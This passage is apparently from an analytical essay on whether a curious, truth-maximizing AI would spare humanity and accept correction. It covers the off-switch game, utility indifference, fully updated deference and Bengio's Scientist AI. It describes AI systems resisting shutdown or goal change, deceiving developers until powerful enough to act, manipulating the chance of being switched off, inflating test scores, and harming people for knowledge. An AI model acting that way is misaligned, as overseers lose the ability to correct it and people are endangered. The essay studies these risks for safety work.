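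Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Elon Musk*. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe if it doesn't exist or is deluded, so it would want intelligence to survive and its own beliefs to be true. It would also be curious about what becomes of humanity. Killing everyone would gain it only a few more solar cells, or a few more robots like the ones it already had, and it would lose everything it could have learned by watching people. Musk doesn't expect people to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, so he relies on its goals to keep them safe. He adds that these are only probabilities.

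The argument is strongest for an AI that already has most of the solar system to itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the curiosity rewards for prediction error and learning progress, notes in a 2017 essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, that life on Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Suppose an AI uses all the rest, and its understanding grows by one unit each time its energy doubles. Taking the last billionth would add

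$$\log_2(1 + 10^{-9}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-9}$$

units. If its only other use for that light is more of the same computing, the AI should leave people alone as long as watching them would teach it even slightly more than this. Humanity wouldn't have to be the most interesting thing in the universe.

The case for protecting humanity looks much weaker if the AI is still on Earth. If it and humanity each use half of the available electricity, taking humanity's share would double the AI's energy and add a full unit, about 700 million times the earlier gain.

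### More interesting than what?

Patel asked Musk whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks. But an AI could turn the Earth into many things besides rocks and identical robots, and Patel suggested that some of them might interest it more. Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. A maximizer would compare humanity with the best alternative, and if it wanted variety, it could make its robots different. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, asks whether an AI that had studied human flourishing for a thousand years would start to find sentient lizard-people more interesting.

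Musk could reply that the AI doesn't have to choose, because it could put the lizard-people on Mars. It could also design lizard-people at any time, but it couldn't bring humanity back after destroying it. A patient AI therefore has a good reason to study people before doing anything irreversible to them. This reason is weaker if the AI can store a detailed record of humanity and study that instead.

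What an AI finds interesting also depends on how it measures interest. Alexander imagines an AI that grows a trillion human fingers in vats because the way fingerprints form turns out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about people. Nothing in the KL agent's goal rules this out, since it seeks information gain and values every bit equally. Alexander also worries that an AI might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than people by some formal measures. An agent that seeks surprise could do this, but the KL agent would have no reason to, because it learns nothing from noise.

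### Experiments and copies

Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might similarly keep people in tanks, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

Experiments often reveal things that observation can't. For example, if lonely people die younger, loneliness may shorten their lives, or illness may make people lonely. An AI could find out by isolating people at random, something human researchers refuse to do for moral reasons. More generally, an AI that may do anything to people can expect to learn at least as much as one that has to leave them alone, because leaving them alone is one of its options.

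Some questions, such as what humanity will become without interference, require an AI to leave people alone. Musk makes roughly this point in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese translation of his October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson. He expects a curious AI to support humanity to see how it develops. But one undisturbed population might be enough to answer that question, and the AI could experiment on everyone else.

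Musk also compares humanity's future to that of chimpanzees, which people could exterminate but have instead given protected zones. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because scientists' curiosity about chimpanzees led some to watch them in the wild and others to infect them with hepatitis in laboratories. In the Isaacson interview, Musk says a far more intelligent AI probably won't care about people at all and may just leave them in their habitat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would be fascinated by them.

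An AI might not need living people even for observation. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations, many of them crude. The AI would have a reason to wait, since a simulation based on a mistaken theory of human beings would repeat the mistake, and the AI would need real people to check the simulation against. It would also need them if it wanted to know humanity's actual future, which might depend on accidents too small to simulate. But if it wanted general principles of intelligent life, a million simulated histories would probably be more useful than one real one.

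Even an AI that wanted to know humanity's actual future might destroy humanity. Mowshowitz points out that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Suppose an AI thinks that 1,024 futures for humanity are equally likely, so it needs 10 bits of information to know which will happen. If its utility depends on how accurately it predicts what happens, it can score perfectly on this question by killing everyone, like the biologist who could burn the ecosystem. The KL agent would gain nothing by killing everyone, because its hypotheses are about how the world responds to its actions, and it would never find out how humanity would have developed. It could gain the 10 bits only by watching. Whether "wanting to understand humanity" is a reason to preserve humanity therefore depends on which of these utility functions the AI has.

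### An inefficient way to produce truths

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

This seems right about people as researchers. If the AI is better than human scientists at every kind of research, it can learn more by using the energy that would have supported them to run computers. People might still be valuable as research subjects, but the AI wouldn't need many of them. A random sample of 1,000 people is usually enough to estimate the share of humanity with some trait to within about three percentage points, and a sample of a million to within a tenth of a point. Musk says many copies of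 the same robot would add little of interest, and by the same reasoning the eight-billionth person adds very little to what the AI could learn from the first million.

Such an AI would care about people's happiness only as something to study. If it was curious about misery, it would want some people to be miserable.

### Losing interest

People tend to lose interest in things they understand, and a curious AI might do the same. Suppose an AI could learn 100 units of information from studying humanity in the first century and half as much in each century after that, or a steady 10 units per century from using the Earth for something else. Studying humanity would yield 12.5 units in the fourth century but only 6.25 in the fifth, so to learn the most, the AI should study people for four centuries and then get rid of them.

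Schmidhuber, who thinks curious AIs would be a good thing, expects them to lose interest in this way. He sounds much like Musk in a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says that AIs will be fascinated by life only until they understand it, and will then find other AIs more interesting. In his 2017 essay, he writes that some will stay fascinated "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", while most will be more interested in the opportunities in space.

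He doesn't conclude that AIs will kill everyone. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares people to ants, which we mostly ignore and which remain extremely numerous. Ants are safe from us as long as we don't want the land they live on. If AIs lost interest in humanity, our safety would similarly depend on whether they had a use for the Earth.

Humanity might never run out of surprises. People keep inventing new music, institutions and technologies, and perhaps a free civilization is open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense, though that depends on the observer. A mind a million times more intelligent than ours might find our next thousand years about as predictable as we find noughts and crosses.

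### Training an AI to seek the truth

So far we have assumed that developers can make an AI curious. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest, and Alexander points out that many different goals can fit the same rewards. Suppose an AI earns its rewards by uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to want knowledge of everything in the solar system. It might then empty the solar system so that there was nothing left to be wrong about. Or it may have become curious only about things that already exist. In that case, it might stop people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated.

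Musk told Patel that reality is the best verifier, since an AI can't design a working rocket if it is wrong about physics. This is a good reason to expect capable AIs to have accurate beliefs about physics. But Patel replied that an AI can be right about physics and still lie to people about what it has done. The models in Epoch AI's test, for example, knowingly inflated their scores. Patel also mentioned physicists who made real discoveries while working for the Nazis or the Soviet Union. Musk answered that they were stuck in those systems. That may explain what they did, but it doesn't show that seeking the truth in physics makes anyone humane. Musk also suggests building tools that trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their origins in its training.

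Yudkowsky and Soares think Musk's plan has already gone wrong. In 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that telling a system to make well-substantiated claims doesn't ensure that it will. It is only weak evidence about a future superintelligence, because instructing a chatbot is different from training a goal into it.

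### A utility function that would work

We could protect people by adding a second term to the AI's utility function:

$$U(h) = K(h) + B \cdot F(h)$$

Here $K(h)$ is how much the AI learns in history $h$, $F(h)$ is 1 if people stay alive and free throughout and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is a bonus. The bonus has to be larger than any gain in knowledge the AI could expect from harming people. If that gain has no limit, no finite bonus is large enough.

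An AI with this utility function would protect people because of the second term, which is a concern for them, and not because of its curiosity. If someone gave it a complete and accurate account of everything it could ever learn from humanity, it would still protect people, but an AI with only the first term would have no further use for them. To write down the second term, someone has to decide what counts as being free, and Musk had hoped to avoid decisions of that kind.

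Mowshowitz notes that "understand the universe" could also mean that humans should understand it. This goal requires people and is still about inquiry. But an AI that maximized human understanding might make everyone study physics all day, or alter their brains so that they learned faster and wanted only to learn. To rule this out, we would again have to specify what makes a human life go well.

Musk doesn't rely entirely on curiosity either. He told Patel he would remind Grok that humanity is "your daddy" and that Grok should expand human consciousness. He also wants AI to maximize the scope and scale of consciousness, meaning both the number of kinds and the total amount. This is a different goal from understanding the universe. It would give some weight to human minds as one kind among many, but an AI pursuing it might create new kinds instead.

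### Does every advanced mind become curious?

If curiosity arose in every sufficiently intelligent mind, developers wouldn't have to train it in. The philosopher Nick Land defends a similar view, which he calls "will-to-think", that a mind that improves its own intelligence will come to want intelligence for its own sake, whatever goal it started with. Recent defenders argue that where minds compete indefinitely, those that pursue knowledge, resources and self-improvement most single-mindedly will win, so these apparent means to other ends will become final goals.

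Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that a mind can get the benefits of curiosity without being curious, by calculating the value of information and investigating whatever is worth investigating. People sense that oddities are sometimes worth a look because looking has been useful in the past, and an AI could draw the same lesson from the record. Calculation could therefore lead it to investigate every strange squawk in the bathroom, or to dig up an odd patch of dirt that happened to hide treasure if digging took little effort, without enjoying the investigation.

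Such a mind would also have no reason to make itself curious. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. If it gave itself a love of discovery, it would spend some resources on discoveries that didn't help it make cubes, and so would make fewer cubes. Its future self would be glad of the change, but the AI would be choosing while it still cared only about cubes. They compare a pill that makes someone curious to one that makes someone love opening car doors, which wouldn't improve anyone's grocery shopping.

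They accept that some AIs may still end up valuing exploration for its own sake, as humans did, but suggest that such an AI might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible if the AI regards its curiosity as just a habit. But if it values discovery the way the cube-maker values cubes, it has the same reason to keep its goal.

The argument from competition is harder to dismiss, but it supports less than Land's defenders claim. Suppose one agent's resources grow by 10% a year, and another's by only 9% because it also investigates questions of no practical use. After a century, the first agent will have about 2.5 times as much as the second. Competition therefore favors learning that increases an agent's resources, whether the agent values learning for its own sake or only wants to make cubes. If the competition never ended, a cube-maker might have to postpone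 making cubes forever, and would then behave exactly like an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake. A prediction about its behavior would be correct, but its goal would still be to make cubes.

Schmidhuber describes a similar process without assuming that it favors curiosity. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that physics and the available resources will determine which utility functions spread, and that the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good. The survivors may well approve of their own values, but that wouldn't show the values are good, because someone who had taken a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes would approve of their values too.

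Limited minds may have more use for curiosity than ideal ones because they can't calculate the value of every possible investigation. A simple drive to explore can be a good substitute while a system is still learning, which is why developers add curiosity bonuses in training. But systems can also learn from human records, or from millions of copies that pool their experience, and may then need little exploration of their own. If training did leave an AI with a lasting drive to explore, it would probably be strongest for the kinds of things that had earned rewards in training, which needn't include people.

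## Would an AI devoted to inquiry accept correction and shutdown?

If curiosity wouldn't make an AI protect people, people would need to be able to correct it or switch it off. Whether it would let them depends on what it wants to find out and why. An AI that wants knowledge for its own sake has a reason to resist shutdown, because it learns nothing while it is off. But an AI that wants to find out what people value, so that it can act on those values, may have a reason to comply, because people's attempts to stop it are evidence about what they value.

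### An AI that wants knowledge for its own sake

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that almost any agent that maximizes a utility function has an incentive to resist shutdown and changes to its goal, because it usually does better by its current utility function if it keeps maximizing that function. Suppose developers wanted a medical researcher but built an AI that values every bit of information equally, and it now studies beetles. It expects to learn 100 bits if they leave it alone and 30 if they change its goal to curing diseases, since medical research also yields some information. It would give up as many as 70 bits to avoid the change.

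Explaining the mistake to the AI wouldn't help. It may understand perfectly well that its developers wanted a medical researcher, but its utility function doesn't give any weight to what they wanted. The explanation mainly gives it evidence that they are likely to intervene. It then has a reason to deceive them, for instance by publishing medical papers until it is powerful enough to go back to beetles. (Several leading language models of 2025 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.)

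The AI would welcome some corrections. If its microscope is out of focus, it will learn more by letting an engineer fix it. It might even agree to a temporary shutdown. Suppose it has ten periods left and expects to learn one bit in each if it has no fault. Engineers want to turn it off for one period to repair a fault that they think halves its rate of learning. If it agrees, it learns 9 bits whether or not the fault exists. If it refuses, it learns 10 bits if there is no fault and 5 if there is. It should agree if it thinks the fault is more than 20% likely, and the engineers' request is itself evidence that the fault exists.

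A correction counts as evidence of error only if the AI could be wrong, by its own standard, about what people want to correct. It could be wrong about its microscope or its reasoning, but not about whether a bit of information about beetles is worth as much as a bit about disease, because its utility function defines them as equally valuable. An AI that wanted to understand whatever is important might take the developers' complaint about its beetle research as evidence that beetles are unimportant, but only if it thought the developers were good judges of importance.

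An AI devoted to inquiry would find permanent shutdown harder to accept than correction, because even a faulty AI learns more than one that is off. This doesn't apply if the AI cares only that someone answers its questions and expects its replacement to do better.

### Rewarding an AI for shutting down

Developers could give the AI some utility for shutting down when they press a button, but Soares and colleagues show that the amount is hard to get right. Suppose the AI will learn 10 bits if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that its developers will press the button. By using up time in which it could have learned one bit, it can hide what it is doing and lower that chance to 10%. If shutting down is worth $c$ bits to it, it will hide when

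$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c \;>\; 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c$$

which is true when $c$ is below 7.75. Suppose it could also use the same amount of time to alarm its developers, raising the chance of shutdown to 90%. It will do that when $c$ is above 10.25. It leaves the developers' decision alone only if $c$ is between those numbers. The less time manipulation takes, the closer $c$ has to be to exactly 10, and the right number changes whenever the AI's prospects do.

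A technique called utility indifference automatically adjusts the reward so that, if the developers press the shutdown button, the AI gets as much utility as it would have expected if they hadn't. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI won't give up anything merely to make shutdown more or less likely. But it also won't give up anything to ensure that the machines it builds will shut down. If it built a fleet of robotic telescopes, it would leave out their off switches if that saved any effort.

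Utility indifference also gives the AI a reason to have itself switched off. Suppose a survey has an even chance of yielding 10 bits or nothing, so it is worth 5 bits on average. The AI could build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the survey finds nothing. The button would then stay unpressed only when the survey succeeds, so the expected value without shutdown would be 10 bits, and the reward for shutdown would be set to match. The AI would build the arm because doing so raises its expected reward from 5 bits to 10, even though the arm does nothing to help the survey.

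Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that meets five conditions. The AI should shut down when someone presses a button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only machines that also shut down when the button is pressed, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They didn't know of a function that met all five. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an AI's goal to meet four of the conditions and extends the method to cover the machines the AI builds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utility functions and proves that they are enough to make an AI corrigible in a simple model with one round of decisions.

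Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the AI's other tasks, so that no amount of knowledge could make up for disobeying one. This violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, but that seems a minor drawback. A more practical difficulty is deciding how far the priority should extend. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behavior no matter what might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

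These proposals add obedience to an AI's goal from outside, and an AI whose only goal was knowledge would have no reason of its own to want it added.

### An AI that wants to know what people value

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues try to make deference follow from the AI's goal. Their AI's goal is to maximize a person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what her utility function is. When considering an act, it has three options. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the act and let her approve it or switch the AI off.

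Suppose the AI thinks the act has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she knows whether the act is good, she will approve it when it is and switch the AI off when it isn't. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the AI should defer.

The AI should also defer if it is 99% sure that the act is good, because acting is then worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person approves exactly the acts that are good for her, deferring is never worse than the AI's other options. Deferring is strictly better if the AI thinks the act could be either good or bad. They compare the result to the theorem that free information can't lower expected utility.

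The AI accepts being switched off by a person because her decision depends on whether the AI's act is good. Lightning might also switch it off, but lightning is just as likely to strike when the act is good, so the AI would have reason to protect itself from lightning. An AI that studies beetles would have much the same reason to protect itself from a developer who wants to change its goal, because the developer's decision doesn't depend on whether the act is good for studying beetles.

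An AI can have a reason to defer to a person even if it knows exactly what she values. She may know a fact about the world that it doesn't, such as that the bridge it plans to drive across has collapsed.

### People who make mistakes

When the AI is 99% sure, deferring is only 0.1 better than acting. If waiting for an answer costs more than that, the AI should go ahead without asking. Human error can have the same effect. Suppose the AI's credence that the act is good is $p$, which is at least one half, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$ whether the act is good or bad. Then

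$$\text{acting} = 10(2p-1), \qquad \text{deferring} = 10(p-\varepsilon)$$

| Credence that the act is good | Acting | Deferring, no errors | Deferring, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In this example, the AI should defer only if the person is less likely than the AI to be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) gives a general formula that allows for any beliefs the AI might have and for people who misjudge good acts more or less often than bad ones.

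Sometimes an AI is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The car is right to trust its own judgment over the toddler's, but an AI that wrongly believes its judgment is better than a human's will also refuse to defer.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to stop an AI from deferring to a human. In its example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking has an expected value of 40. Asking her first raises this to 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will mislead him, he should book without asking. He might mishear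 her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Any chance of a misleading answer, however small, will lead an AI that is confident enough to stop deferring.

This is consistent with the theorem about free information, because that theorem assumes that the agent may ignore what it learns, while an AI that defers has to do what the person decides. Suppose 2% of Alice's answers are misleading. If Rob asks and then makes up his own mind, he will book the hotel whatever she says, so he gets 40, the same as if he hadn't asked. If he defers, he gets only about 39.7. An inquirer can therefore be eager to hear what people think and still not let them decide.

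Rob may prefer not to listen. Neth points out that agents sometimes refuse free information if they give extra weight to bad outcomes or have imprecise credences. An agent can also refuse it because it doubts that it will respond correctly. In the example with 99% confidence, suppose the person is always right but there is a 2% chance that Rob will do the opposite of what her answer supports. Hearing the answer then has an expected value of 9.7, less than the 9.8 from acting immediately. Neth expects advanced AI systems to have such doubts, because exact updating takes an infeasible amount of computation and any physical system can malfunction.

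Neth concludes that attempts to prove that an AI will defer face a dilemma. Strong assumptions make a proof possible, but real systems may not meet them. Weaker assumptions fit more systems but don't prove much. Neth also argues against settling for an AI that nearly always defers, because a single failure could be irreversible, and misleading answers are too common for us to assume that failures would be rare.

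The off-switch game was attractive because the AI would ask people, so designers wouldn't have to write down human values correctly. But if people sometimes make mistakes, whether the AI asks depends on its starting credences about what they value. I think this is Neth's most important point, because those credences may be just as hard to get right.

Gaps in people's preferences make this worse. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who has to choose between two options she can't compare, as people often must when they rate language models' answers. She may pick one today and the other next week. An AI that assumes she has complete preferences will interpret the switch as an error, and the more errors it attributes to her, the less reason it has to defer to her.

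### Fully updated deference

The table also shows why deference may not last. As the AI's credence rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the advantage of deferring to someone who makes no mistakes falls from 4 to 0.1. An AI that is good at learning what people value will therefore have less and less reason to let them decide, much as Mentee let its mentor choose less often as it learned. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference and argue that it can make an AI resist shutdown long before it has finished learning.

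Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off, which shows that people don't want those. Suppose making the right thing is worth 1 and anything else 0. Guessing between the two remaining theories then has an expected value of 0.5, so if people would achieve 0.7 by themselves, shutting down is better than guessing. But the AI could refuse to shut down, question people until it knows which theory is right, and then act. Even if the questioning uses up a tenth of the value, this is worth 0.9, so the AI will refuse.

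In the game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about her values. They acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for deference: well-calibrated uncertainty, a person whose decisions are informative, and no other source of information about her values.

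The AI's refusal leaves people better off if one of its three theories is right, since they get 0.9 instead of 0.7, but it is a disaster if all three are wrong. In an Astral Codex Ten dialogue illustrating this, the AI asks people their favorite color, they answer red, and it kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. In a similar example from Soares and colleagues in 2015, an AI wants to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It still resists people who try to switch it off because they don't want it to drug anyone.

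Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game, replied that such an AI is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He said an AI that starts with weak assumptions would learn gradually, and would be cautious and ask permission in the meantime. He also argued that the AI should ask people before continuing to observe them, because it might be using scarce resources or blocking train tracks while observing. He added that if the AI ended up with a goal that gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

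Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops inquiring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth having, even if it is still uncertain. It can foresee that point and protect itself until then. Yudkowsky thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write would give the AI values far from their own. If the rule were perfect, people wouldn't need to stop the AI, but they still wouldn't be able to.

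Astral Codex Ten suggests that they mainly disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's 2019 book on AI, also questions how Russell's approach would deal with an AI that learns everything it can and then refuses correction. But it says this may be fine if the AI really can work out people's true preferences.

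Russell's point about asking permission to observe is good, but it doesn't solve the problem of human error. If an AI is 99% sure that staying on is good for people, and a mistake either way would be equally bad, it will let them decide whether to shut it down only if it thinks they are wrong less than 1% of the time.

A model can also be uncorrectable without having an absurd goal. In Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a programmer's sign error is enough. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A risky act is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants, and a safe act is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function has a plus where it should have a minus. An AI with this error calculates that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes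 the risky act no matter what the person tells it or what it learns about her preferences.

The faulty AI does this damage in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in the other cases, so the AI does more harm than good on average. Adding an off switch that the AI may ignore doesn't help. If engineers instead hard-code it to obey shutdown orders, the person can choose the safe act and stop the AI when it is faulty, which gives an average result of 0.9. Even this fails if the AI can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey concludes that an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter before its uncertainty could replace a working off switch.

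### Would a question that never closes help?

An AI that would stop deferring to people once its inquiry succeeded might keep deferring if the inquiry never ended. An inquiry into what people value could be endless, since new technologies keep giving them new things to want or fear, and they sometimes change their minds about old ones.

But uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn any more about its utility function acts as if it were certain that the function is the average of the possible ones. Suppose an AI will never be more than 60% sure that some act is good, and people are no better at judging it and are wrong 40% of the time. Deferring is then worth 2, the same as acting, so even a slight delay would give the AI a reason not to ask. The AI will keep deferring only if people continue to know something useful that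 it doesn't.

That is hard to guarantee, because people's answers to old questions help the AI predict their answers to new ones. Suppose it correctly predicts what people will want from a new technology 60% of the time at first, and 99% of the time after a thousand technologies. New questions still come up, but by then the AI has a reason to defer only if people are wrong about their own interests less than 1% of the time.

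An AI that treated its values as provisional, as London and Mohseni recommend, might be more receptive to correction, since talking to people could be a good way to refine those values. But their argument doesn't cover people who want to replace the AI's values, and it gives the AI no reason to keep accepting corrections once it has finished refining them.

Endless curiosity about people could even make an AI harder to switch off. In the off-switch game, the AI cares only about the result for the person. Suppose it also wants to understand human values for their own sake, and staying on is worth an extra $k$ to it. If it is 60% confident that an act is good for her, acting immediately is worth $2 + k$. Deferring is worth $6 + 0.6k$, because the AI stays on only if she approves. The AI therefore prefers to act without consulting her once $k$ exceeds 10, the harm a bad act would do. If it can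 disable the switch, ask her opinion and then choose, it gets $6 + k$, which is better than deferring for any positive $k$. An AI with an endless supply of interesting questions about people might have a very large $k$.

Designers could instead keep the AI artificially unsure, for example by never letting its credence in an act rise above 0.6. It would then defer even about acts that its evidence makes 99% certain. If people make no mistakes but each request reduces the payoff by 0.5, they get an average of 9.4 from such acts instead of 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off in simulations. The AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more acts to choose from. Most people would probably accept a loss of this size to keep control over acts that can't be undone. But the AI would be a worse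 inquirer, because its designers would stop it from believing what it had learned about people.

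## Can inquiry be pursued without a maximizer?

Several designs let an AI believe whatever its evidence supports and change what it does with those beliefs, instead of keeping it artificially unsure.

To compare them, suppose a laboratory is testing a new alloy that should conduct electricity less well as it warms, but one sample conducts better above 80 degrees. The sensor may be faulty (credence 0.6), the sample may be contaminated (0.3), or there may be an effect nobody has described (0.1). Swapping the sensor would settle whether it was at fault, and a chemical analysis would settle whether the sample is contaminated. An agent that maximized information gain would want both tests, and then more samples, furnaces and time.

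### An AI that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One part generates theories that could account for the data. Another uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question, such as a 0.6 probability that a sensor is faulty. The design keeps the credences of expected utility theory but has no utility function.

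"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Of these, the Scientist AI is meant to have only intelligence in full. It can act only by outputting a probability, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next.

The AI still maximizes the accuracy of its predictions, but only by adjusting its beliefs to fit a fixed set of data. This training rule applies Konek and Levinstein's distinction between fitting beliefs to the world and making the world fit beliefs. Without the rule, as Bengio and colleagues recognize, the AI could have the same reason as Carr's biologist to make the world more predictable.

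Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out two main requirements for the training. The first concerns the data. If a technician writes "the sensor is fine", the data record only that the technician wrote it. Whether the sensor is fine remains a hypothesis, so the AI should learn to estimate what is true instead of imitating what people say. (This is less help with philosophy. The data can record that someone called torture wrong, but the design doesn't guarantee that the AI will converge on the moral truth.)

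The other requirement is that training must never reward a version of the AI for what happens after people use its predictions. If two versions fit the data equally well but one leads the laboratory to order fewer tests, the trainers must not keep it for that reason. They may still train the AI to predict the effects of its own predictions.

From these and further assumptions, Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of some specified harm too far even with a safety filter:

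$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training error, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction $10^{-20{,}000}$ of predictors would make them all. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the estimate depends heavily on it. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors and 1% of predictors had it, the fraction would be 1%. Nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly, and a failed search for dangerous predictors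 wouldn't show that they are rare.

Even a harmless predictor can become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asks it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and then does it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the Scientist AI design will run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. Bengio now plans to build agents from a predictor. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said the next step is to ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and he expects similar guarantees to hold.

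An agent that always took the action most likely to succeed would still be an expected utility maximizer, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it also had to keep the risk of harm below a fixed limit, it would violate independence, like the laboratory with a minimum safety score, but it would pursue its goal as hard as the limit allowed.

### Does choosing an experiment bring agency back?

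In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training a separate generator to suggest experiments, with more informative ones suggested more often. Swapping the sensor has an expected information gain of 0.97 bits, and analyzing the sample has one of 0.88. If the probabilities were proportional to information gain, the generator would suggest swapping the sensor 52% of the time and analyzing the sample 48%. It learns from simulated experiments, in which the AI picks a theory, predicts a result, and works out how much that result would have taught it. A safety filter rejects dangerous suggestions, and people run the experiments.

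The generator scores an experiment as the KL agent would, but it considers only one at a time, so its scoring doesn't favor building a better instrument first or staying switched on afterward. However, this depends on what counts as one experiment. Putting an AI in charge of the laboratory for a year to see what it finds could count as one, and it would probably be more informative than swapping a sensor. Bengio and colleagues recognize that an AI designing experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information. They would exclude such plans from the experiments it considers, but someone would have to define what counts as tampering.

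Training the generator on real results would bring back more agency. If developers rewarded it for how much people learned from its suggestions, it could increase its reward by exaggerating the promise of certain experiments so that people would run them. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues excludes this kind of feedback from the predictor's training and allows laboratory results only as new data for a later training run.

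Even so, the AI, the generator and the staff together form an agent that seeks information. The predictor alone is more like Guilielmo's detective on the sofa, who receives information without inquiring. The design relies on people to decide whether to inquire, so it protects them less the more automatically they approve suggestions.

### A locked room and a time limit

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keep the maximizer but limit its goal to reward in the current episode. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in information, reads its answers and rewards them. Opening the door ends the episode, so BoMAI's rewards are already fixed by the time it could affect the outside world, and money or furnaces outside the room would be useless to it.

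BoMAI can satisfy all four axioms within an episode, but its utility function doesn't cover the rest of the future. Like Mentee, it explores through a human mentor and eventually does at least as well as the mentor if its hypotheses include the truth.

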